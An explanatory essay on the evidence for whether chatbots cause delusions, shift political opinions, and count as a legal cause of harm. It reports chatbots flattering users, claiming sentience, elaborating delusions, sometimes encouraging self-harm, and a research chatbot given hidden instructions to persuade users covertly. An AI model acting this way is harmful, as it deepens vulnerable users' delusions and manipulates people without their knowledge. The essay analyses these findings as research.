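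*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes an "amplification spiral" in which chatbots combine sycophancy with two other behaviors. They copy a user's vocabulary and style, and they generate new material from the user's history and ideas. In one case from news reports, a man asked ChatGPT to check a receipt from a Chinese restaurant for hidden messages. It agreed that the receipt needed analysis, then claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Sycophancy could explain why ChatGPT agreed, but not where these details came from. Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis and acknowledge that "No reported case has established a causal relationship" between AI use and delusions.

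A little arithmetic shows how such a loop could harm a few people badly and most people hardly at all. Suppose that when Lena's conviction rises by one point, the chatbot's replies become $a$ points more affirming, and that each extra point of affirmation raises her conviction by $b$ points. An initial rise of one point then grows to

$$1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-ab}$$

as long as $ab$ is less than 1. If it is 1 or more, her conviction keeps rising for as long as the conversation continues. For a user with a $b$ of 0.5, replacing a fairly neutral chatbot ($a = 0.5$) with a very agreeable one ($a = 0.9$) raises the total from 1.3 points to 1.8. For a user with a $b$ of 0.9, the same replacement raises it from 1.8 to 5.3. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that people with psychosis may be at greater risk partly because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, which would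 mean a high $b$. In this model the user's predisposition and the chatbot's design multiply each other.

### Simulated users and test prompts

Dohnány and colleagues tested the feedback loop between chatbot and user by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worried employee and another play a chatbot. Each conversation began with the employee's suspicion that coworkers had deliberately left them out of lunch. A third copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Over 300 conversations, paranoia in the chatbot's messages predicted paranoia in the employee's next message (coefficient 0.37), and the employee's paranoia predicted the chatbot's slightly more strongly (0.45).

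This shows that the loop can arise in text. But the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and the employee was also a language model. We can therefore learn something about $a$ from the simulation, but almost nothing about $b$ in human beings.

Other researchers send prompts to commercial chatbots and have clinicians grade the replies. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) summarises a study by Shen and colleagues, who gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements typical of psychosis and 79 neutral ones of similar length. For the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times higher with the psychotic prompts than with the neutral ones. For GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version, they were about nine times higher. We would expect some gap, since it's hard to give a dangerous reply to a neutral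 prompt. The difference between versions is more useful because it suggests that a developer can change how a chatbot responds to the same delusional statement.

These experiments used single prompts to models that are now out of date, and no patient read the replies. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) write in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* that nobody has shown that such evaluations predict what happens to high-risk users. Many of these evaluations also miss harm that builds up over a long conversation, which is the kind the feedback loop would produce.

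### Logs of real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the real conversations of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers used a language model to label them and checked a sample by hand. The model's labels matched the majority human label 78 per cent of the time.

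The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 per cent of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21 per cent. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as average. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent.

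Moore and colleagues had no comparison group and excluded logs without signs of delusion. Chatbots may flatter people who stay well just as often, in which case flattery alone could not explain why these 19 people came to harm and others didn't, though it could still be part of the cause. The link between romance and long conversations is also ambiguous. A chatbot's declarations of love may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may invite those declarations.

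*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used nearly the same messages to study who influences whom. Users endorsed a delusion in 15 per cent of their messages and chatbots in 29 per cent of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs far better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. This is better evidence than the simulation because the users were real, but a third factor could produce the same pattern. If Lena has been awake for 30 hours, her messages may grow stranger all night, and a chatbot that elaborates on the first of them will seem to have caused the rest.

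Larger collections of logs can show how rare such exchanges are. Augustin and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 of those conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Logs like these don't show what happened to the users afterwards.

### Trials that assign people to chatbots

An experiment with human participants can measure whether a chatbot's agreement changes what people think. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* cites *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which found that popular models validate users 50 per cent more than humans do. In its experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with an agreeable model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. This is experimental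 evidence that $b$ is above zero for ordinary quarrels. But stated intentions after a short exchange can't show whether months of agreement can turn a suspicion into a delusion.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a longer experiment, with 20 daily sessions. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, at several strengths, and randomly assigned people to the different versions. This design is promising because it isolates one trait that a developer could change and lets researchers plot the effect against the strength of that trait.

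An experiment can measure the effect of having a chatbot only if some participants go without one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games; 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought their task had on their relationships. The Replika users felt a greater desire for company after one week and after two, but not at the end. In a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22 per cent of respondents had kept using Replika, compared with 62 per cent who had kept playing word games.

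The trial also seems to offer limited reassurance about vulnerable people. Guingrich and Graziano divided the 78 Replika users who finished into 31 who were more vulnerable, based on loneliness, mental health conditions and similar measures, and 47 who were less vulnerable. The more vulnerable users did not report a greater social impact than the others. But with groups this small, the comparison had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about two thirds of a standard deviation or more, which is large for this kind of research.

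The measure of impact is a bigger problem because participants themselves rated how much Replika had helped or harmed their relationships. Someone drifting away from friends because of a chatbot might not notice, or might be pleased. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more positive effects on their relationships, with no corresponding change in their social health scores.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned each of 981 people to one of nine versions of a daily task with ChatGPT. The versions combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of topic. After four weeks, participants were very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. Since everyone used a chatbot, these changes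 could have come from something else, such as the season or the holidays.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. Critics of chatbots usually want to cite this finding, but the researchers did not randomise time, so it may reflect confounding. Voice users seemed to do better than text users when the analysis held daily time constant, but the voice itself had led people to spend more time. Adjusting for time can therefore bring back confounding, as counting only the regular attenders could in the biology trial.

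Participants in both trials spent far less time with chatbots than the people in the reported cases. In one trial, ten minutes a day for 21 days came to three and a half hours. The average participant in the other, the MIT and OpenAI trial, spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT. Augustin and colleagues mention a man with no previous mental illness who had spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot.

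### Companion users on Reddit

Researchers can study longer use by following people who chose to use chatbots. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 Replika users on Reddit from phrases such as "my Replika". They collected each person's posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They compared these users with people who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who used voice assistants, and people who had not posted about AI assistants.

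They first matched users who had looked similar beforehand, then compared the changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{Replika}_{\text{after}} - \text{Replika}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{control}_{\text{after}} - \text{control}_{\text{before}})$$

Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, which Yuan and colleagues count among the possible benefits, but they also used more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

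This method removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as a lifelong tendency to depression. It assumes that the groups would have changed in parallel without Replika, which is doubtful here. If a man's wife dies in March and he starts using Replika in April, his posts will contain more grief and loneliness after April whatever Replika does. The start date is also imprecise, because a user's first post in a forum may come long after their first conversation with Replika. People who join a forum about companionship may also have found somewhere to write about feelings they already had.

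*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of another service, Character.AI, twice. It linked sustained companionship with a chatbot to less contact with other people, and through that to lower well-being. Repeating a survey gives better evidence of what came first than a single survey does, but an event between the two surveys could have changed both chatbot use and well-being.

### Why trials miss rare illnesses

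Researchers can't ethically give a very agreeable chatbot to people with emerging delusions. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that trials of chatbots as therapy also tend to leave out people in acute or high-risk states. These limits protect participants but exclude most of the people in whom we would expect severe harm.

In the general population, the obstacle is numbers. Suppose that heavy chatbot use raises the pre-ChatGPT rate of new psychotic disorders by half, from 26.6 to 39.9 per 100,000 adults a year. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, each group in a year-long trial would need about

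$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2} \approx 295{,}000$$

people, where $p_0$ is 0.000266 and $p_1$ is 0.000399. (The 1.96 allows for the possibility that chatbots protect people instead of harming them.) A four-week trial would need almost four million in each group. Among 981 people followed for four weeks, we would expect 0.02 new cases. If chatbots made psychosis ten times as common, we would still expect only 0.2, so most trials of that size would not see a single case.

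A trial would need far fewer participants if all of them were predisposed. With the invented risks from earlier (2 per cent a year without heavy use and 3 per cent with it), about 3,800 people in each group would be enough. But it would be wrong to expose predisposed people to heavy use, and the trial would be impractical in any other group.

Researchers could avoid this problem by randomising protection instead of exposure. A company could give half of its heavy users a less agreeable model, or reminders to stop and sleep, and leave the other half with the ordinary product. A service with hundreds of millions of users could easily find 590,000 participants, but identifying those who had fallen ill would be harder. The company has users' conversations but not their diagnoses, and people might stop mentioning their delusions to a less agreeable model. The trial would therefore need participants'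 consent to link their accounts to health records.

### GPT-4o as a natural experiment

Sometimes a company changes the exposure for all its users at once. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model overly agreeable, then withdrew it within days. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests, and it later announced a final withdrawal for February 2026. If GPT-4o made people ill, rates of illness should have risen and fallen around these dates.

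*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that the number of Reddit posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT, such as using it for mental health support or becoming attached to it, began to rise in May 2024. This was long before the subject was in the news, so publicity can't easily explain why the rise began. But the posts show how people used ChatGPT, and many may have benefited.

A small effect on psychosis would be hard to detect from the April rollback. The rollback looks like the cleanest test because it was sudden and unplanned, but it was also very short. In a country with 40 million users, we would expect about 205 new cases of psychosis in an ordinary week. A 5 per cent increase caused by the update would add about ten, while chance alone typically moves the weekly count by about 14. Psychosis also develops over weeks or months, so any extra cases would not all have appeared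 in the same week.

The later withdrawals have a different problem, which is that taking a model away can itself cause distress. Many users described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and some reacted to its loss with something like grief. If users' mental health worsened after the withdrawal, that would not show that the model had been good for them, just as withdrawal symptoms don't show that a drug was healthy. Comparing the paying users who got GPT-4o back with the free users who didn't would not solve this, because the people most attached to the model had the most reason to pay.

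A convincing study would need the date each person's symptoms began, taken from records that clinicians kept in the same way before and after the release. It would also need data on who used which model and for how long, and a comparison group, such as users of a chatbot that did not change that month. The researchers should decide in advance how long after each change they expect an effect. A rise in illness after the release would be suggestive, but the evidence would be much more persuasive if illness rose more among heavy users, fell again after the switch to GPT-5, and neither rose nor fell in the same way among users of other chatbots.

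### Harms that chatbots prevent

Chatbots may also keep some people from becoming ill. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Heinz and colleagues of Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, among American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms fell significantly more in people who used it than in people on a waiting list. This is evidence of benefit, but the trial compared Therabot with no new treatment, so it doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. It also doesn't show that a general chatbot would help in the same way.

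Evidence from studies without a control group is weaker. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used another therapeutic chatbot. Within ten weeks, depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, although the researchers classed 57 per cent of participants as non-responding. People often seek help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. Some of the researchers also worked for the chatbot's maker. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, tracked users of the chatbot Ash for four weeks, again without a control group, but they checked for inflated self-perception, a possible harm that studies of therapeutic chatbots have rarely monitored.

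Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Benefits were common across the group, but people who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more harmful behaviour by chatbots and more reliance on them. Most participants were already receiving clinical care, and the most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden others. Without a chatbot, some participants might have told no one, which is worse than talking to a friend, the alternative critics often imagine.

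Even a good trial of a chatbot's net effect could miss serious harm. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 distressed people would have a crisis this year without a chatbot, and that the chatbot prevents 60 of these crises but causes 40 others. The total would fall to 280, and a large enough trial would correctly show a small benefit of 20 fewer crises. Yet the chatbot would have caused one in seven of the crises that remained. If its developer could have built a less agreeable version that prevented the same 60 crises and caused only ten, the total would have been 250, which is 30 fewer than with the original version.

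## Does AI persuasion change minds or strengthen existing views?

Suppose Ruth leans towards one candidate for mayor, and twenty minutes with a chatbot makes her sure. The conversation has reinforced her view. If she had leaned towards the other candidate and switched, it would have converted her. It could also have made her more likely to vote without changing her opinion, which campaigners call mobilisation. People who fear that chatbots will manipulate elections usually mean conversion, while people who reply that chatbots only amplify what voters already think mean reinforcement.

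Opinions are much easier to study in trials than psychosis, because they can change within minutes and a small change does little harm. Researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assign some people to talk with a chatbot that argues for one side and others to a control group, then ask everyone again. The effect is the difference between the groups' average final answers, usually adjusted for each person's first answer.

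### What the control group gets

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The main control group had no persuasive conversation, so the comparison measured the total effect of the AI's arguments. On average, a conversation of about nine minutes moved people 9.4 points towards the position the AI argued for.

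To test how much the conversation itself mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message from the same model instead of talking with it. Talking with GPT-4o was 2.9 points (41 per cent) more persuasive than reading its message, and talking with GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points (52 per cent) more persuasive. These figures imply that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points, so roughly 70 per cent of the effect didn't require a conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, so the added effect of conversation is less certain than the effect of AI's arguments in general.

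A trial that compares AI with a human persuader measures how much more persuasive AI is than a person would be in its place. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held short debates against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 per cent compared with a human who lacked them, but it was not significantly better than a human when it lacked them too.

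Salvi and colleagues originally concluded that the personal facts significantly helped GPT-4. In a 2026 correction, they fixed a calculation error and withdrew that conclusion, because the difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.07). In the much larger British experiments, personalisation added less than half a point.

Newer models are more persuasive than even expert humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points. The AI moved people by 4.6 points more, or about 13 in total, so only about a third of its effect was beyond what an elite debater achieved.

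The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

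The right control for Ruth depends on what she would have done otherwise. The 4.6 points matter to a campaign that could hire champion debaters, but no one would have sent one to talk to Ruth. If she would have spent those twenty minutes watching a cookery programme, the total effect is the better measure.

### Opponents, supporters and people in between

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* describes experiments that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran before three national elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). People who already supported their chatbot's candidate became only slightly more favourable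 towards that candidate (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

Lin and colleagues' main analysis compares people who talked to chatbots arguing for opposing sides, so the gap between the two groups combines both chatbots' effects. That gap was 2.9 points in the United States and about 10 points in both Canada and Poland. If the Canadian chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 5 points. When the researchers told the Canadian chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank to about 4 points.

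The chatbots also mobilised American supporters. After talking to the chatbot that favoured their candidate, Harris supporters said they were 2.4 points more likely to vote, and Trump supporters 2.6 points. Most of the increase came from people who had not already said they were certain to vote. Each American chatbot increased the intended vote for its candidate by a similar amount among supporters and opponents. Lin and colleagues suggest this came mainly from mobilising supporters and persuading opponents. In Canada, they found no significant mobilisation overall.

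People's views on an unfamiliar question are easier to change. Lin and colleagues also studied a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic substances. Among people without extreme views, those the chatbot urged to vote yes ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those it urged to vote no. Even strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards yes relative to a control group, while strong supporters moved 5.6 points towards no. These groups had only about 100 to 200 people each, but the 22.7-point gap is much larger than the 2.9-point gap in the presidential race.

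In the 2025 British experiments, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed, compared with 9.4 points overall, which shows that AI can do more than strengthen views people already hold. Opponents often move further partly because they have more room on the scale. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, while someone who starts at 20 can rise by 80. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that opponents are more open-minded than supporters.

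A person who moves from 10 to 25 has changed their view a lot but still disagrees. To measure conversion, researchers need to count how many people change sides. In the 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of the people who had opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to various groups of human persuaders. Some of the 48 per cent may have been close to the middle and might have changed their answers after any conversation, so the 16.5-point difference between the AI and the human persuaders is more informative than the 48 per cent.

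Before these election studies, the best-known evidence that AI can change minds concerned conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a chatbot reduced belief in such theories by arguing with people who held them. Later trials have supported the finding. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials that found an average reduction in belief of 0.45 standard deviations. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories, so changing people's minds does not necessarily bring them closer to the truth.

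Much of the effect fades. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 British experiments retained 36 to 42 per cent of the change. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about a third remained in the American election experiment. In the 2026 experiments, after five to ten months, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

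### Chatbots that agree with the user

In these trials, the researchers told the chatbot which side to take. Nobody gave Ruth's chatbot a side, and it may have followed hers. The same tendency to agree could feed a delusion, but here it might make a voter too sure of an ordinary opinion.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Rathje and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Extremity and overconfidence are different outcomes. Ruth could come to support her candidate more strongly, or her support could stay the same while she stopped considering that she might be wrong. Either change would reinforce her existing view, but a survey that recorded only whom she supported would miss both.

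A chatbot can increase confidence without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people used a chatbot to help them discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Unmodified chatbots behaved much like chatbots instructed to provide confirming evidence. After three rounds with an unmodified chatbot, people's confidence had risen by 5.4 points on average, a small effect. People who instead saw random sequences that fitted the true rule often saw numbers they didn't expect. Ruth's chatbot could have a similar effect if it told her only about her candidate's real achievements.

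This experiment was about numbers, and the 5.4-point rise is a change over time, so some of it may have come from practice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the study of personal quarrels, used a better comparison for our purposes. Its 1,604 participants got either an agreeable or a less agreeable response, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of agreement. A developer could use the same design to compare two versions of a model on political questions.

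Most persuasion trials could miss reinforcement because they report an average shift in one direction. Suppose a chatbot agrees with 500 people who lean left and 500 who lean right, and each group moves 5 points further in the direction it already leaned. The average opinion hasn't changed, so a standard analysis would find no effect, but the groups are now 10 points further apart. To detect this, researchers need to measure how far each person has moved away from the middle and compare that with a control group.

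Users' own arguments can also reinforce a view. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people tended to move towards the side they had argued for, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with personal information about them. The researchers had assigned the sides at random, so people weren't necessarily strengthening their original views. They may have persuaded themselves by making the case. Something similar might happen to Ruth if she spent most of her twenty minutes explaining to the chatbot why her candidate should win.

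### When nobody pays the voter to listen

Participants in these trials talk about politics because researchers pay them to, whereas voters using a chatbot on their own can leave or change the subject. Velez and colleagues therefore tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began so that they would be familiar with it.

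For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot could do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The others used a normal chatbot. At the end, a randomly chosen group of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a payment of $1,500 a month, which the researchers treated as a hypothetical ballot proposal, the open conversation moved 21 per cent of people. The hidden persuasion moved about 1 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

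Low exposure explains only part of this tenfold gap. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to come across basic income in the hidden condition. After five weeks only a third had, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the service. Even then, 40 per cent never saw it mentioned. Being in the hidden condition raised the share of people who met at least one argument against their view by 51 percentage points, which implies an effect of about

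$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.067$$

standard deviations on the people whom the arguments reached. (The paper gives 0.068.) Reaching everyone would therefore only have doubled the average effect. The remaining gap is more than fivefold, and it probably exists because the hidden arguments were weaker. The sentences mentioning basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words in the open one. Some of the effect had also had weeks to fade.

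A company could give its chatbot stronger instructions, but users might notice. Even with these cautious instructions, people in the hidden condition were more likely to say that the service was biased and trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. But Velez and colleagues' chatbot always argued against the user's view, so their result provides little evidence about chatbots that agree with users, who may be less likely to object.

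Political conversations are rare in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. About 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation. But a small share of conversations can involve a larger share of people. If every conversation had an independent 0.51 per cent chance of being about an election, someone who had ten conversations a week for eight weeks would have about a one in three chance of discussing an election at least once. In practice, election conversations are probably concentrated among people who follow politics closely, whose minds tend to be harder to change.

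### What it costs to persuade a voter

A campaign could also pay to bring voters to its own chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared this with ordinary campaigning. In the first experiment, people either talked to a chatbot or watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state price for college. Both raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later, with no clear difference between them.

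The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching someone divided by the effect on that person. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to their chatbot. They paid about $3.68 for each conversation, so with a lasting effect of 5 percentage points the cost per persuaded voter was

$$\frac{\$3.68}{0.05} \approx \$74$$

Offering people a dollar to talk reduced the cost to $53, and recruiting them through a paid survey site reduced it to $48. Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary campaigning through unskippable video advertisements costs $100.

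This comparison favours the chatbot, because Chen and colleagues reduced the video's effect to allow for distracted viewers but left the chatbot's effect unchanged. They asked 12 experts how much of an effect measured in a survey would remain in real advertising. The median answer was 14 per cent, but they used the lowest, 1 per cent. At 14 per cent, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot's effect also fell to 14 per cent of its original size, it would cost roughly $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. The true reduction for chatbots may be smaller, since people who accept an invitation to talk are paying attention. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions could overstate the chatbot's effect, and the ranking depends on those assumptions.

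The chatbot is also harder to scale up. The version of the Meta ad that offered a dollar reached 8,253 people, and only 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes, even if the full survey effect carried over. These prices come from older models and a small advertising test. Newer models are more persuasive, but that doesn't help if people won't talk to them.

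### From one conversation to an election

Suppose Ruth's city has a million voters, 10 per cent of them undecided. A chatbot favours one candidate, and talking to it makes an undecided voter 20 percentage points more likely to choose that candidate. This is a large effect, similar to the one Velez and colleagues found for a single open conversation. The number of extra votes is

$$\text{extra votes} = N \times u \times r \times e$$

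where $N$ is the number of voters, $u$ is the share who are undecided, $r$ is the share of undecided voters who discuss the election with the chatbot, and $e$ is the effect of a conversation. If 2 per cent of undecided voters do so, the chatbot reaches 2,000 people and adds 400 votes, or 0.04 per cent of the total.

| Undecided voters reached | Extra votes | Share of all votes | Extra votes if a third of the effect lasts |
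|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 0.04% | 133 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 0.2% | 667 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 1% | 3,333 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 2% | 6,667 |

The conversation is equally persuasive in every row, so a laboratory trial would give the same result whether the chatbot went on to add 400 votes or 20,000.

Reinforcement can add votes too. Suppose another 450,000 people already support the candidate, and 10 per cent of them talk to the chatbot because supporters are more interested in the race. If the conversation makes each of them 2 points more likely to vote, it adds 900 votes. That is more than twice as many as the chatbot gains by converting 2 per cent of undecided voters, even though the effect on each person is a tenth as large. That 2-point increase is close to the American results, but those results were based on people's own estimates of how likely they were to vote, and actual turnout may have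 changed less.

All these figures rest on the assumption that the chatbot favours one side. If it agrees with everyone, it will also mobilise the rival's supporters, and the extra votes may cancel out. Vote shares would then stay almost the same, but voters would be more certain of their views and perhaps further apart.

A small net effect can still decide a close race. If the candidate a chatbot favours would have lost by 300 votes without it, 400 extra votes change the result. But in a race that close, the result might also have been different without a popular leaflet or a rainstorm in the rival's strongest district.

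## What must be proved in law for an AI system to count as a cause?

If Martin sued the company behind his chatbot for negligence, he would have to prove that the company owed him a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused his injury. Lawyers divide causation into two stages. Factual cause is about whether the carelessness made a difference to the injury. Scope of liability, known in older cases as proximate or legal cause, is about whether the company should be liable for an injury its carelessness helped cause. How much difference the carelessness made mostly matters later, when the court sets the damages.

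Suppose Martin's sister breaks her wrist on the hospital steps while visiting him. She would not have been there if he had stayed well, so anything that caused his relapse was also a factual cause of her injury. But hardly any court would make a chatbot company pay for the wrist. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American law, which many judges follow, people are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. An overly agreeable chatbot is dangerous because it may feed delusions, and a visitor's fall on the hospital steps is not part of that risk.

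In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that factual causation is more likely than not. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), one of the state's standard jury instructions, cite rulings that a mere possibility is not enough and that the defendant wins if the probabilities are evenly balanced. A plaintiff with a 51 per cent chance of being right therefore gets full damages, while one with a 49 per cent chance gets nothing. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), a UK Supreme Court decision, Lord Phillips acknowledged that this standard makes some defendants pay for damage they didn't cause and lets others avoid paying for damage they did cause. He also quoted a Scottish judge, Lord Prosser, who said that a medical expert who finds a link slightly more probable than not will want to investigate further, whereas a court will treat it as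 proved.

### The harm without the wrongful conduct

The usual test of factual cause is the but-for test, under which the defendant's conduct was a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. "Conduct" here means the wrongful part, such as negligence or a product defect. If Martin's complaint is that the chatbot was too agreeable, the legal comparison is therefore with what would have happened if he had used a chatbot with reasonable safeguards, rather than no chatbot that winter.

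The choice of comparison can decide the case. Suppose Martin's chance of a relapse was 50 per cent with the actual chatbot, 35 per cent with a careful version and 20 per cent with none, and that a riskier option never prevents a relapse that a safer one would have allowed. Then 60 per cent of relapses like his depended on having the chatbot at all, but only 30 per cent depended on the company's carelessness. The chatbot was more likely than not a cause of his relapse, but he would lose because the carelessness probably was not. If a careful version would instead have persuaded him to see his doctor and cut the risk to 10 per cent, 80 per cent of such relapses would have depended on the carelessness, and he would win.

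Manufacturers can use the same comparison as a defense. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), which the California notes discuss, a driver blamed a defect in her car for her broken ankles. General Motors had evidence that the crash would have broken them even without the defect. The state's Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have told the jury that, if this was true, the defect was not a cause.

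### Substantial factors in California

California's main test is whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. The Supreme Court of California adopted this wording for all negligence cases in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). A 12-year-old boy who couldn't swim had drowned on a trip to a lake with another family. The jury found the family negligent but decided that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death. In a study that the court cited, 23 per cent of people had misunderstood that term, for example as "approximate cause". The court worried that jurors would look for whatever came closest to the harm in time or place, and it rejected the jury instruction that used the term. The change matters for chatbots because the user's own act is nearly always the last one before the harm.

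Under the current instruction, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Judges usually add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Under another instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor remains liable even if someone or something else contributed substantially to the harm as well.

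In California, it would be a defence that Martin would have had the same relapse anyway, but not that he was already vulnerable. People who say that a chatbot only amplified an illness often mean that the person was already vulnerable, but argue as if they had shown that the same harm would have happened without the chatbot.

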